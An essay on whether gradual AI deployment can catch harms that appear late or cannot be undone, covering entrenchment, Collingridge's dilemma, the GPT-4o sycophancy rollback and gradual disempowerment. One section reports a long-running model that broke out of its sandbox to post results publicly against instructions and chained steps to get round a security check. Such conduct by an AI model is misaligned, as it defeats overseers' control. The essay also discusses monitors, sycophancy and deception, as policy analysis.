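# Delayed and irreversible harm as a limit on correcting AI's effects on society through gradual deployment

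## How gradual deployment is meant to catch mistakes

Gradual deployment means releasing a technology in steps that add users, capability or autonomy, so that each step can inform the next. The practice is much older than AI. Drug companies try a new medicine on a few dozen volunteers before thousands of patients, and software firms often switch a feature on for one customer in a hundred before the rest get it. AI developers call their version iterative deployment. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists it as a principle in its statement *How we think about safety and alignment*.

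Under gradual deployment, a fault might reach a thousand people instead of a hundred million, so it does less damage and the developer can fix it before the next step. But this works only if someone sees the harm, traces it to its cause and acts while people can still undo it. Some harms of AI, such as scams and leaks of private data, appear quickly. The dispute over this approach is mostly about harms that may build up gradually. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the loss of human skills and of critical thinking as examples.

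### What a developer can phase in

The most familiar way to deploy gradually is to add users in steps. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's own staff had already been using the model for weeks, and large corporate customers received it switched off by default, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. Adding users makes rare faults easier to detect. If a fault strikes one user in ten thousand, a trial with a thousand users has roughly a one-in-ten chance of showing it, while a hundred thousand users should produce about ten cases. But the steps in the Astra launch were only days or weeks apart, which is long enough to catch a crash but far too short to catch a problem that takes a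 year to develop.

A developer can also hold back some of a system's capabilities. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" on its own scale for cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI therefore planned to give the most advanced of these features only to a small group of testers.

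Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as running code or shopping online) is designed to work without its user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very able agent still has low autonomy if it must ask before each action. They grade autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has widened the autonomy of its coding agent Claude Code in stages. Users first approved actions one by one, then could opt in to an "auto mode" in which an automated check reviews the actions instead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps in an update to its *Auto mode is now the default in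 Claude Code* (2026).

Developers only partly control the pace of gradual deployment, because users can give an AI more autonomy even when the product stays the same. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and they grant it more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

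### The correction loop

Between a mistake and its repair lie six steps:

1. Exposure: people start to use the technology, or to live with its effects.
2. Harm: some of them end up worse off.
3. Observation: somebody notices that something is wrong.
4. Attribution: somebody works out that the technology is the cause, and how.
5. Decision: a person or body with the power to act decides to act.
6. Remedy: the change takes effect, and the harm stops or shrinks.

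*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an initial harm from its later impact. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails and gets into an arms manufacturer's files, which is the initial harm. The later impact is the lives lost after a foreign state buys the files and copies the weapon. The distinction is useful because a remedy that comes too late to stop the break-in may still prevent the deaths.

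In an ordinary shower, the whole loop takes a couple of seconds. The water scalds, and the bather feels it, knows the tap is the cause, and turns it back. Even a modest delay disrupts this. Donella Meadows, who wrote about complex systems, once used a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System*, she recalls the water swinging from hot to cold and back again. With a delay that long, a bather keeps turning the tap before the last turn has taken effect.

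Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to bring in measures against smoking after people widely understood its harms. By then there was little left to discover, and the delay was in acting on what people already knew.

Finding the cause of a harm can also be the slow step, even when people are looking hard for it. A November 2023 article in The Conversation describes software that American courts used in bail decisions, partly in the hope of reducing racial bias. Instead, fewer black defendants went free. Engineers noticed and kept releasing new versions, but none helped. It took 17 years from the system's introduction for a researcher to find that the problem was in how judges used it. They were more likely to overrule the software when its advice did not fit their stereotypes. This is one case, described briefly in an opinion piece, but it shows a problem missing from the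 shower example, which is that people can have feedback all along and still correct the wrong thing.

### When a correction comes too late

Feedback latency is the time from first exposure until someone has observed a harm and traced it to its cause. Response lag is the time from then until there is an effective remedy. Better measurement would help with a case like the bail software, which had a long feedback latency. It might do very little for one like smoking, where the harm and its cause were already known but the response lag was long.

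Meanwhile, the technology becomes entrenched, as habits, skills, investments, interests and institutions grow up around it and make it hard to withdraw. Entrenchment is partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and diffuse, so by the time regulators act, they face constituencies with an interest in its continued use. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add some less obvious obstacles. Competition can lead rivals to put all their effort into improving the same design, until nobody is exploring an alternative. Experts who are committed to a technology may shield it from criticism. Scale also slows any response, since large units with long lead times and specialised infrastructure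 are expensive to change once they exist.

Irreversibility is the extreme case, in which nobody can undo a harm or the adoption of an AI system without unacceptable losses, even after learning the cause. There are several kinds of irreversibility, and each prevents correction in a different way.

Physical irreversibility arises when the harmful thing itself persists. Lead from petrol stays in soil after emissions stop, and CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, stay in the air. Harm that continues after its cause has stopped is called residual harm, and a ban does not remove it.

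Biological harm becomes irreversible when the opportunity to treat it passes. A child whose lazy eye goes untreated through the early years may have poor sight in that eye for life, because the visual system has passed the stage at which it develops. Unlike harm from pollution, this harm becomes permanent at a different time for each person. A remedy that comes five years late may still work for younger children but be useless to those who have already passed that stage.

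Institutional irreversibility is an extreme form of entrenchment, in which firms have reorganised around the technology, the people who knew the old way have retired, and laws assume that the technology exists. These changes are reversible in principle, but reversing them may require more than any government is willing to do. Bernardi and colleagues worry about this kind of path in the labour market, where mass dissatisfaction and instability after a major disruption could be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation would have been.

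Informational irreversibility sets in fastest. Nobody can take back a published fact or a model's published weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because anyone can copy them. Bernardi and colleagues report that someone leaked the weights of Meta's Llama model online one week after Meta made them available to researchers on request. Meta had started a gradual deployment by limiting access to selected users, but after the leak it could no longer decide whether to widen that access.

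All of this gives the condition on which the defence of gradual deployment turns. It can correct a harm only if

feedback latency + response lag < time to entrenchment,

where the time to entrenchment, like the latency, starts at first exposure. Take a technology that becomes too costly to withdraw after eight years. If a harm takes three years to trace and two to remedy, there is time to spare. If it takes seven years to trace, people learn the truth a year before the technology becomes too costly to withdraw, and this does them no good, because the remedy still needs two. The correction window is the period in which people can already recognise the harm and can still undo it at acceptable cost. It lasts five years when tracing takes three, and one year when tracing takes seven. To succeed, the response has to fit inside it.

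Meadows wrote that the length of a delay matters relative to how fast the system changes. If the system also has a threshold beyond which damage is irreversible, delay leads to overshoot and collapse, according to a copy of her essay on the AYE Conference site.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because individuals can suffer permanent harm while society still has years to change course. The Conversation's article recounts how the Dutch welfare system used algorithms to detect fraud and how officials demanded hundreds of thousands of euros from people over a simple mistake on a form. The full problem took years to come to light, and by then some of those people had killed themselves. Correcting the system afterwards was possible and worthwhile, but it could not help those who had died. The pace of release also matters. If a developer releases a new model every six months and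 a harm takes five years to trace, about ten more models will be in use before anyone understands what the original one did. The release is still gradual, but the developer cannot learn about that harm from one model in time to change the next.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the two positions

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, stated an older form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, but can rarely do both at once. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough about the consequences to justify it. Once the consequences are apparent, in the words that Genus and Stirling quote, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 its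 design and use were easy to alter, but no one could foresee air pollution or lead in petrol. Decades later the effects were plain, but cars were everywhere. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can both discover a mistake and undo its harm quickly and cheaply. Gradual deployment is an attempt to follow that advice, and the condition above is a test of whether it has succeeded in a given case.

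One view is that learning from use is the best method available, because nobody can work out a technology's effects on society by reasoning alone, small steps keep mistakes small, and people adapt as they go. The record since Collingridge wrote gives this view some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts much of environmental regulation as a success, because even new technologies tended to do harm through familiar flows of material and energy, and controls lagged but caught up. The article adds that this is a success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. It also finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people and institutions respond to a technology, or when the capability is diffuse and weakly defined. AI's effects on society fit both descriptions fairly well.

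The opposing position is that some harms appear too late for gradual deployment to catch, so a release can look successful at every step and still lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen. This position has a weakness that Croy found in Collingridge's work. Keeping a technology easy to reverse requires spending money and giving up benefits, and someone who claims to know nothing about the coming mistakes cannot say how much of either is justified without making some prediction.

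Both sides accept the inequality but disagree about the sizes of its terms and what changes them. Much depends on how people learn about slow harms. If they learn mostly by using a technology on a larger scale (learning by doing), holding back delays the discovery. If they learn mostly by letting time pass at a fixed scale (learning by waiting), expansion only harms more people before anyone knows. The two sides also disagree about whether warnings were missing in the historical cases or were available but ignored by people with power. To show that a technology caused a harm, researchers usually want a comparison group of people or places not yet exposed, and fewer of these remain as a popular technology spreads. Measuring an early outcome that predicts a slow one, which statisticians call a surrogate, could shorten the wait if the prediction holds. For AI in particular, the two sides also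 disagree on two factual questions, how soon its harms become visible and how quickly its users reach the point where they can no longer easily do without it.

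## The case for learning from use

The argument for gradual deployment usually starts from a view of how AI will progress. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do) to arrive as a sudden jump, from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. On that view, developers learn little about what comes after the jump from systems released before it, and can only practise by treating weak systems with much more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2, a text generator that it announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full for fear of malicious use.

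OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI as just one point along it. If neighbouring systems in the series are alike, the faults of the current one help predict the faults of the next, and real use is a good way to find them. In the company's words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI thinks AI researchers disagreed so sharply about the release of ChatGPT because some expected a jump to AGI and thought the release made AGI more dangerous, while others expected steady progress and saw a chance to learn.

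The approach should work better when the gaps between releases are small. In an April 2023 post quoted in Willison (2023), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed releasing successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. He wanted AI to have "early and frequent contact with reality" so that people would notice when their predictions were wrong. Users would get a series of slightly better models instead of occasional large upgrades, and a worrying ability might show up while it was still weak.

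OpenAI doesn't claim that learning from use will always be enough. It says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive, and that a future model's risks might be unacceptable even given its benefits. OpenAI might then restrict the model to trusted users or a closed environment, or release only what the model produced, such as a new drug, without releasing the model itself.

### What limited use revealed in 2026

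OpenAI's best evidence for its approach comes from its own staff's use of a model, which the company described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). The model could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have blocked outside access, and then posted the results on a public website. In another case, it got around a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

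OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour. The company suggests that tests designed for shorter tasks are likely to miss unwanted behaviour of this kind, because a model that works for days has many more chances to show it.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that reviews a model's full sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention.

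This is a company's account of its own work, and it gives no count of incidents and no dates for the pause. The replay was also an imperfect test, since the model doesn't misbehave the same way every time. Further incidents led OpenAI to pause other work in August and September. Still, the account's main claim is believable, partly because it requires OpenAI to admit that its own tests had failed. A few dozen more test cases written in advance might not have helped if nobody had thought to test for that behaviour.

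The conditions for correction were about as favourable as they could be. OpenAI had records of what the model did, staff could compare its actions with their instructions, and one company could switch it off. Even so, other people had already seen the public post before OpenAI closed it, which it did quickly. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited the post, including one produced by another company's model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The information was harmless (a better way to train a small language model), but OpenAI could not have taken it back if it had been dangerous.

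### Small failures before large ones

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made a more general version of the argument in August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. His very rough guess was a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from longtermists, people who prioritise the far future. His main reason was that gradual development would let researchers correct AI systems as they went. He expected the systems to fail in survivable ways before they were capable of fatal failures. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) called his 90 per cent figure unusually high.

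Learning from use only helps if researchers fix the underlying fault. Shah knew that several people in the field expected them to patch the symptom instead, release the system again and hope for the best. As a counterexample, he pointed to the large amount of research that followed when someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly. Developers kept deploying the systems while researchers looked for a fix, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

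The fairness example is good evidence that researchers pay attention to problems they notice, but weaker evidence that they solve them. The engineers behind the American bail software also noticed a problem, but their fixes didn't work. Shah said that historical case studies could change his mind about how AI researchers would handle problems.

His estimate also leaves out the kind of harm most relevant to feedback latency. Shah thought that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people, and that it would be very surprising if nobody had caught a weaker system doing this first. But he also described a scenario without deception, in which people hand more and more of the economy to AI systems that run it better than they could, until people have little say in it. In that case there may be no small failure to learn from, because each handover is an improvement at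 the time.

By 2025 Shah was at Google DeepMind and was the lead author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which still relies on continuous progress. It assumes that capabilities won't jump unless inputs such as computing power and research effort do. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, for example if AI speeds up AI research. This qualification is important for slow harms, because smooth progress doesn't shorten the wait for an effect on children that takes ten years to appear.

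### Why small steps might be safer

In a forum comment replying to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), OpenAI cofounder John Schulman gave an engineering reason for small steps. *AGI Ruin* argues that people must get a dangerously capable AI right on the first critical try, because a failure would kill everyone. Several of its points assume that the AI would have to do something very unlike anything in its training.

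AI systems tend to behave most predictably in situations like those in their training and testing. Schulman therefore suggested raising the stakes, the length of tasks and the system's autonomy a little at a time, so that each release would need good behaviour to extend only slightly beyond what people had already checked. Each generation of AI could also help people supervise the next before they gave it any power.

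A forum member called Vaniver objected that some abilities don't grow smoothly. A system can memorise more and more of the times table, but at some point it may work out how multiplication works, and then it can suddenly multiply numbers it has never seen. Schulman agreed that abilities sometimes appear abruptly. He replied that developers could still take small steps in deployment, for instance by limiting how much work the AI does without close supervision. They could also limit how far a new system's behaviour departs from that of a version they know to be safe. For this he proposed a standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

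D = Σ p_new(a) × ln[p_new(a) / p_safe(a)]

Here p_new(a) and p_safe(a) are the probabilities that the new and the safe system take action a, and the sum runs over all possible actions. D is zero if the two systems behave identically and rises as they diverge.

Vaniver doubted that limiting D would be enough, because a dangerous change might affect only a small part of a system's behaviour. A calculation supports him. If the safe system takes some harmful action once in a million cases and the new one takes it once in a thousand, D is about 0.006. If the safe system uses each of two greetings half the time and the new one uses the first 60 per cent of the time, D is about 0.02. The harmless change is therefore more than three times as large by this measure.

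Yudkowsky's own reply was to ask what anyone could usefully do in small steps before a less careful rival destroyed the world six months later. Schulman's answer was safety research, regulatory bodies and monitoring systems. Vaniver accepted that small steps are safer than one unprecedented step and was unsure only whether developers would have that choice.

I don't think any of them would have claimed that the argument covers slow social harms, and it mostly doesn't.

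A step that barely changes what the AI does can still change society a lot. For example, if ten times as many people start using the same chatbot, D is zero.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a case that depends less on developers. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) starts from the fact that experts disagree deeply about AI's risks and are unlikely to agree soon. A restriction based on one forecast may do a lot of damage if the forecast is wrong. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever harms occur and to recover from them.

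They would put many defences near the point where harm occurs. An AI model that writes a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, while an email provider can see who sent it and how many other people received it. They also think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because one company's failure could affect everyone. They are optimistic partly because they think AI spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

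OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the internet. People reduced the internet's risks to a level society could live with by building a field of cybersecurity, with encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency teams, rather than by relying on a single policy or company. OpenAI wants the equivalent for AI. It also argues for measuring AI's effects in practice, since the effect on jobs, for example, has been hard to predict. But it applies the lighter approach only to AI at around the level of late 2025, and holds that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them robustly.

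The comparison with cybersecurity favors the case for learning from use, because a company that has lost its files has a strong reason to find out why. Gradual harms often lack such an obvious victim. When a harm appears late, resilience may be the most useful part of the case, since some protections work even if nobody knows the cause. Unemployment insurance, for example, helps people who lose their jobs whether or not economists have worked out that AI was responsible.

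### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI's correction of a sycophantic chatbot shows how quickly a company can find and fix a problem after release. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

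Feedback latency was therefore about three days, if it includes the time taken to recognise the update as the cause, and response lag was about two days. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong slightly later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, attributing the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them.

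The same account complicates the case for small steps. Before the full release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The problem became clear only after a much wider release. This supports the idea that people learn by using a technology on a larger scale, but it also shows that a gradual release can fail if the developer measures the wrong thing.

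The correction was quick because users could recognise the flattery within a single conversation and because OpenAI still had the old version. The update was only four days old, so nobody had reorganised their work or life around it. If the flattery had been mild enough for users to keep enjoying it, the ratings would have stayed good and OpenAI might have received no complaints.

### The cost of waiting

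People who favour learning from use assume that serious harms usually appear soon after exposure, or at least in a milder form while there is still time to act. They also think critics underestimate what is lost by waiting. While a developer holds back a release, patients go without better treatment and students without a tutor. The developer also learns less, and if its models keep improving in the meantime, everyone else has to adjust to a bigger change when it does release one.

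Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a Politico podcast in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*. He would reject restricting AI enough to rule out major cyberattacks, misuse and fraud, because he expects people to do far more good with it than bad. But he made an exception for truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control, as Mediafax's *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI* reported.

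Cybernews collected some of the angry replies. Senator Bernie Sanders asked which bad things Altman meant, and suggested mass unemployment and a mental health crisis among children. The technology company Proton remarked that Altman was happy to accept bad things as long as they happened to someone else. This complaint is reasonable, since AI may benefit some people while harming others who never agreed to the trade. But it doesn't show that waiting would do no harm.

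A rough calculation shows what the two sides would have to estimate. Let B be the benefit lost in each year of delay, T the length of the delay in years, p the chance that the delay reveals a harm in time to prevent it, and L the loss that people would then avoid. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × L > B × T.

If a two-year delay costs $10 billion a year and has a 10 per cent chance (p) of revealing the harm, the loss avoided (L) has to exceed $200 billion to justify the delay. Defenders of deployment can also argue that p is often close to zero for slow harms. If a harm takes five years to appear and hardly anyone is using the technology, a two-year pause may reveal nothing. But L can be enormous if the harm is irreversible, so even a small p might justify a long wait. An economic model by Joshua Gans examines whether people can learn enough from small-scale use over time.

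OpenAI accepts some delay. In September 2026 Altman said he suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set the company's pace from then on, according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*. He has also described a harm that would be hard to catch in the way OpenAI caught the GPT-4o problem. News From The States reports his concern that people could come to depend on AI without realising it, and that society could "veer in a sort of strange direction" with no ill will from anyone. His example was young people who rely too heavily on ChatGPT for major emotional decisions, and he said OpenAI was still trying to understand how to respond. He thought this reliance would be dangerous even if the advice were better than a human therapist's. Users who get good advice have little reason to complain, so complaints may not reveal the problem.

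## The case that some harms show too late

Critics of gradual deployment worry most about harms like Altman's example of young people who rely on ChatGPT for emotional decisions. The users are content, and more people sign up every month. The critics' argument doesn't depend on developers being careless. Even if OpenAI fixed such a problem as fast as it fixed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, many people could be using the product by the time the company learned of the harm.

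### How far a technology spreads before the correction

Suppose a technology spreads steadily and reaches everyone after R years. If feedback latency is L years and response lag is A years, the correction arrives L + A years after the start. The share of people exposed by then is

min(1, (L + A) / R),

where "min" only keeps the share from rising above 100 per cent. Take a harm with a latency of three years and a response lag of two. If the rollout takes ten years, the technology has reached 50 per cent of people when the remedy takes effect. If the rollout takes twenty years, it has reached 25 per cent. Slowing down helps, as defenders of gradual deployment would expect.

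Now suppose the harm takes 20 years to trace, with the same response lag. The correction arrives in year 22, after both rollouts have reached everybody, so taking twice as long hasn't reduced the share of people exposed. To keep that share to a quarter, the rollout would have to take 88 years. The formula doesn't include the number of steps, so dividing a ten-year rollout into a hundred careful stages would expose just as many people.

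Popular products can spread much faster than this. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023 and about 1.2 billion in September 2026. If it had harmed its 2023 users in a way that took about three years to show, it would have had twelve times as many users by the time the harm appeared. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a writer with ties to OpenAI, puts the number of users at "nearly a billion", which would make the rise closer to tenfold.

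But the formula counts everyone exposed, including people who may escape harm. Suppose the harm develops only after L years of personal use, and anyone who stops earlier is fine. When the correction arrives, only people who started in the first A years of the rollout will have used the technology for L years. With a response lag of two years, that is 20 per cent of people in the ten-year rollout and 10 per cent in the twenty-year one, even if L is 20. In this case, slowing the rollout reduces harm. The critics' arithmetic is strongest where exposure does damage that stopping can't prevent, or where people can no longer stop.

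Harm from chemicals can take decades to come to light. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts how toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont realised around 1961 that low doses of PFAS, a group of synthetic chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. DuPont suppressed the evidence. PFAS got into raincoats, food packaging, drinking water and people's blood, and public research took decades to link them to cancer and weaker responses to vaccines. DuPont's suppression caused some of that delay, so better science alone would not have eliminated it.

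According to the essay, some harms of AI will probably build up in a similar way, though the analogy is imperfect. The number of chemicals to regulate is fairly limited, while new AI models keep appearing, and a small change can make a model much more or less safe. Developers can therefore fix a model far more easily than anyone can remove a chemical from the blood. But researchers who follow chatbot users for ten years will be measuring the combined effect of many models.

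Someone can accept all this and still doubt that waiting would help. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* notes that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 and slowly to climate change. It doesn't assume that a pause would give society useful time to adapt, especially if the risk from AI is more like climate change, "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". This is a good objection to a pause, but it gives little reason to worry less about slow harms, because a society that treats them as it did climate change will be slow to respond whatever developers do.

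### When the technology weakens those who would correct it

The response lag is fixed in the formula, but the technology might lengthen it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. A firm needs workers and a government needs taxpayers, so neither can ignore people for long. If machines become more competitive at this work, decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will lose out to those who don't. People could lose control of their civilisation this way even if no AI system tries to seize power.

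Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people may not notice the harm and stop it, because pressure on one part of society spreads to the others. For instance, workers who lose their jobs might ask the government for protection. But if most of its revenue comes from automated firms, the government has less reason to listen to the workers and more reason to listen to the firms. The workers may also get their news and political advice from those firms' products.

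In an invented example, the response lag starts at two years and grows by six months for each year the technology is in use. A harm that takes three years to trace then takes another three and a half to remedy. In a steady ten-year rollout, the correction comes when 65 per cent of people are exposed. If the lag had stayed at two years, the figure would be 50 per cent. A harm that takes ten years to trace takes seven more to remedy. Late discovery therefore delays the start of the response and also leaves people less able to respond.

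*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how an economy could get into this position through small decisions that each save time or money. Once AI runs some operations, others need AI to keep up. Eventually, removing AI from essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse, much as switching off the power grid would cause immense harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline so subtly that people give up their authority before anyone notices. It notes that Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to find the tipping points beyond which human influence is badly compromised, so at present it would be hard to say how close any institution is to one.

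The best objection is that slowness should make the problem easier to solve. The rough notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, posted on the Alignment Forum, contrast a gradual loss of influence with a coup or a sudden AI takeover, which people might recognise only when it was too late. A gradual loss would give people time to understand what was happening, and they could use powerful AI to help them respond. They would also have a very strong reason to act if everyone stood to lose.

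The notes also question the economics. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own capital and receive the income from AI's work. These owners and a few political leaders would be few enough to coordinate. The author thinks there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though AI systems do what they are meant to do, but guesses that these are ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

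This makes the disempowerment of all humanity seem less likely, but most people could still lose power. For a person who has lost both wages and political influence, it hardly matters that a few dozen owners and officials are still in charge. For most people, a gradual concentration of power would be the kind of late harm that the critics fear.

The owners might also keep power only in name. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has no say over the money. But people noticed when British kings were losing their power. Charles I fought a civil war with Parliament and was executed.

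Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this sort of conflict. In those accounts, the only feedback makes the problem worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the technology has had its full effect. American politics offers some support for this, since fear or dislike of AI unites voters in both parties, according to *It's 2030 and we fucked up*.

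Jedlička makes a strong case against any forecast in which nobody resists. But he doesn't claim that resistance will succeed, and he counts lock-in among the forces that will shape the outcome. Opposition can be widespread and vocal but still come after a technology has become too hard to withdraw. Gradual disempowerment is much more plausible as a claim that people will resist too late than as a claim that they will fail to notice.

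### Harm from answers that each look acceptable

A harm can also stay hidden because nobody is checking the thing that changes. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for the way safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use when it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. A developer who samples thousands of answers and finds nothing unacceptable has not shown that the system is safe to use every day for years.

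Li and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user may find it harder to consider any other. They offer this as an illustration of the risk and don't claim it happens with every system.

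A calculation shows how such a pattern could pass every check. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her colleagues are against her, which is odds of one to four, and each conversation raises those odds by 5 per cent. After one conversation she puts the chance at just under 21 per cent, a change no reviewer would worry about, but after fifty she puts it at 74 per cent.

The effect of each answer may also grow. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system which can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the system's answers affect how soon this happens. A test at launch might correctly show that no single answer can do much harm. A year later that could be false, even if the model has not changed, because the user has come to trust the system.

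Li and colleagues explain why these harms are hard to detect. Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and send it to the developer, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgment leaves no such record. The cause is also hard to establish. If a user becomes more isolated, the chatbot may have contributed, or the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. An average over all users can also hide a group that is doing badly.

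Institutions can accumulate harm in the same way. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares hiring software that rejects a candidate outright with software that ranks certain candidates somewhat lower for every job. The outright rejection is easy to see, but the effect of the lower rankings can be just as serious over time and is far less visible.

Even a defender of gradual deployment can find this kind of harm plausible. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* is optimistic and supports continuing the practice, but its guess is that if advanced AI does turn out badly, it will be through a combination of many factors rather than a single event or cause.

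But small effects don't always add up. If the woman in the calculation also talks to a sceptical friend after each session, and the friend lowers the odds by 5 per cent, she ends up at about 18 per cent after fifty rounds, slightly below where she started. Li and colleagues accept that later experiences can weaken a harmful pattern, and that repeated use can help people learn or feel less lonely. They therefore ask researchers to specify in advance what would count as an adverse outcome. Otherwise their thesis would be hard to test, because someone could always say that the harm was there but too gradual to see.

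Regulators had a similar dispute over low doses of chemicals and radiation. Under some models, any dose adds a proportional risk, while under others, exposure below a threshold is essentially harmless. The choice of model can change the estimated risk by orders of magnitude, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*. With chatbots, it isn't even clear how to measure the dose. It could be hours of use, the number of personal decisions discussed, or how often the system agrees with the user.

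Li and colleagues think the main objection to their proposal is that following people for years is expensive and could delay products that would help them. They reply that the evidence required should depend on the product, so a tool for one isolated task needs much less study than a permanent personal adviser. Developers could meanwhile try out safeguards that are easy to reverse.

Releasing a personal adviser while studying its users is a reasonable compromise, but the product keeps spreading until the study produces results. If the study and the rollout both took ten years, everyone would already have the product when the study finished. The study also puts users' privacy at risk, because detecting a harmful pattern may require someone to keep and examine their most intimate conversations.

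### When a good measure stops being one

Any form of gradual deployment needs something to measure at each step. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o episode proved misleading within days, but a measure can also work well for years and fail later. According to the over-optimisation argument, people who pursue a measured goal can change society to the point where the measure no longer tracks what they valued. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

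In an invented example, a school system judges AI tutoring by homework marks, but its goal is for pupils to be able to do the work themselves. If a pupil gets h hours of AI help each week, the homework mark is 50 + 5h, and the score on a test without AI is 50 + 6h − 0.75h².

| Hours of AI help a week | Homework mark | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 59 |
| 4 | 70 | 62 |
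| 6 | 80 | 59 |
| 8 | 90 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 35 |

Suppose a trial covers zero to four hours. Marks and unaided scores rise together across the three rows, with a correlation of 0.96, so marks look like an excellent measure of ability. The school system then adds two hours each year and monitors the marks. They rise by ten points with each increase, even when the increase makes pupils less able.

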